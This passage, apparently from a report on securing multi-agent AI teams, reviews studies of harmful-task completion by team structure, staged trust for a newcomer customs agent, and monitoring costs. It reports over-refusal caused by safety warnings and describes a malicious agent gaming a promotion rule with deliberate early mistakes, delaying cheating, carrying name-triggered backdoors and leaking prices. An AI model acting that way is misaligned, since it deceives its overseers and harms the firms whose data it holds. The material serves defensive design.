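| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents much less willing to accept harmless requests, while the vaccines had no measurable effect on acceptance. The difference was greatest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Either set of instructions prevented every explosion, but the model's acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92 per cent to 26 per cent with the passive instructions and 17 per cent with the active ones. An example of a bad request may help an agent tell bad requests from unusual but harmless ones, while a general warning makes both look suspicious. Warnings had a similar effect on the healthy kitchen and chess teams.

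The purchasing team could vaccinate its own three agents, for example by giving them a memory of politely refusing to tell a newcomer about prices. However, accepting harmless requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and the experiments included only one kind of attack.

### How team structure changes the damage

The same request can do more harm in one team than in another. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to differently organised teams. The attacker was a malicious user, and no agent was hostile. The results are therefore relevant to a malicious newcomer only if it can pass requests to honest colleagues. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed:

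| Structure | Web browsing | Writing code | Using a desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists who all talk to each other | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

No structure was safest in every setting. Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists often fail to recognise a harmful task because they see only a small part of it. In the browser tests, a coordinator might ask one agent to click a button and another to fill in a form, and neither request looks dangerous. In the coding chain, later agents probably mistook a harmful design for an ordinary specification. Giving all agents a shared memory consistently reduced harm in only one of six comparisons.

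The choice of model can matter more than the structure. In every configuration, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks.

Giving every agent as little information as possible protects secrets, but these results show that it also makes harmful requests harder for honest agents to recognise. The purchasing team should restrict what the customs agent sees but let the agents that act on its advice see the whole order.

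*From Thinker to Society* (2026) cites experiments in which hierarchical teams coped better with hostile or faulty members than flat teams or chains did, because managers filtered out their subordinates' errors. This only helps if the manager is honest, since hostile agents did the most damage from central or powerful roles.

The customs agent also shouldn't write directly to the team's shared memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that an attack becomes much harder to undo once memory and network structure are involved. The freight agent can instead enter each approved code and note its source, which would also make it easier to find all the customs agent's codes if the team later expels it.

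### Widening rights step by step

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes four stages for each of an agent's skills. The agent first only observes, then produces drafts that a person reviews, then proposes actions that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the first stage, promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must agree. If quality drops, the agent automatically loses the stage. A pilot tested the quality of the agent's answers but not these rules.

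Taken literally, the promotion rule would never promote an agent that makes no mistakes, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A malicious agent could satisfy the rule by making a few deliberate mistakes early on. A fixed limit on the correction rate, with no requirement to improve, would avoid both problems. Weber and Taneja also point out that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend occasionally planting errors the reviewer should catch, which in customs work could be wrong tariff codes.

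Careless approval is a serious concern wherever a person has to approve an agent's actions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of the requests were probably harmless, but someone who almost always clicks "approve" may well miss a bad one.

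Linking rights to skills stops an agent from earning trust with easy work and using it for risky work. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can assess potential customers on its own but may only draft contract negotiations. Legal commitments and large refunds always need approval, and no agent can edit its own trust level. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets an agent ask for more authority but not judge the evidence for its own promotion. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) automatically demotes an agent only in the category of work where it fails too often.

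*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of a permanent agent identity. A team can do this and still let agents earn rights over time. Parkinson and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, giving an agent a small set of permanent rights and letting it borrow from a wider set when a task needs them. Borrowed rights expire automatically. The customs agent's record could determine which rights it may borrow, and it would receive only those needed for the current shipment.

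### The customs agent's rights

The purchasing team could start with these limits:

| Time | What the agent may do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Read a description of the goods in one shipment and propose a tariff code | A broker checks every code, and access ends with the shipment |
| After a month of good work | File codes for familiar, low-value goods through the team's own software | A broker checks a random fifth before filing, and the team can withdraw the right immediately |
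| Never | See negotiated prices, coordinate other agents, vote on its own work, pass its rights on or change its own limits | The team's software enforces these limits |

On the first day, the agent doesn't need to know who is importing the goods. If the team withholds the importer's name, a backdoor that reacts to that name can't activate unless the description identifies the importer. The team can also rewrite the supplier's description in a standard form, which may remove a code that an accomplice has hidden there.

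A declaration has to state the value of the goods, so an agent that filled in the whole form would learn what the firms paid. After a month, the customs agent can instead send only the tariff code to the team's software, which adds the importer and the price. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting the details of each action in this way, as well as which tools an agent can use. It also recommends measuring how often such limits block legitimate work and how much effort they require from people.

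A month of good work is fairly weak evidence. If the broker has checked 40 codes and found them all correct, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate on similar shipments is below about 7 per cent. The agent may also have waited until now to start cheating, so the broker should keep checking codes at random.

Suppose the broker checks a fifth of declarations and recognises every false code among them. A malicious agent then gets an average of 0.8/0.2 = 4 false declarations through before the broker catches one. If the value limit keeps the damage from each below $1,000, the average loss is at most $4,000. The chance that the first ten all get through is still about 11 per cent. Checking half the declarations would reduce the average to one false declaration. Unlike a trial before admission, these checks include the real orders that might trigger a backdoor.

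The limit has to cover all of an owner's agents together. Otherwise, an owner with ten agents could cause ten times the damage without any one agent exceeding its limit. As long as the team can't tell who owns each newcomer, it should set one combined limit for all newcomers.

The early stages also cost money, because the team pays a broker to check every code in the first month. The agent may save the broker some research, but the team gets little benefit from automation until it gives the agent more rights. If the team imports goods only twice a year, hiring the broker directly would probably be cheaper.

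The limits on information need the most care, because the team can't undo a disclosure. Parkinson and colleagues warn against letting an agent combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out. They treat an agent as still having data after the team withdraws access, because the agent may remember it. The customs agent reads suppliers' documents, which are untrusted, and runs on its owner's server, so everything it reads has already left the team. If it sees the negotiated prices once, its owner can keep a copy after the team revokes every permission.
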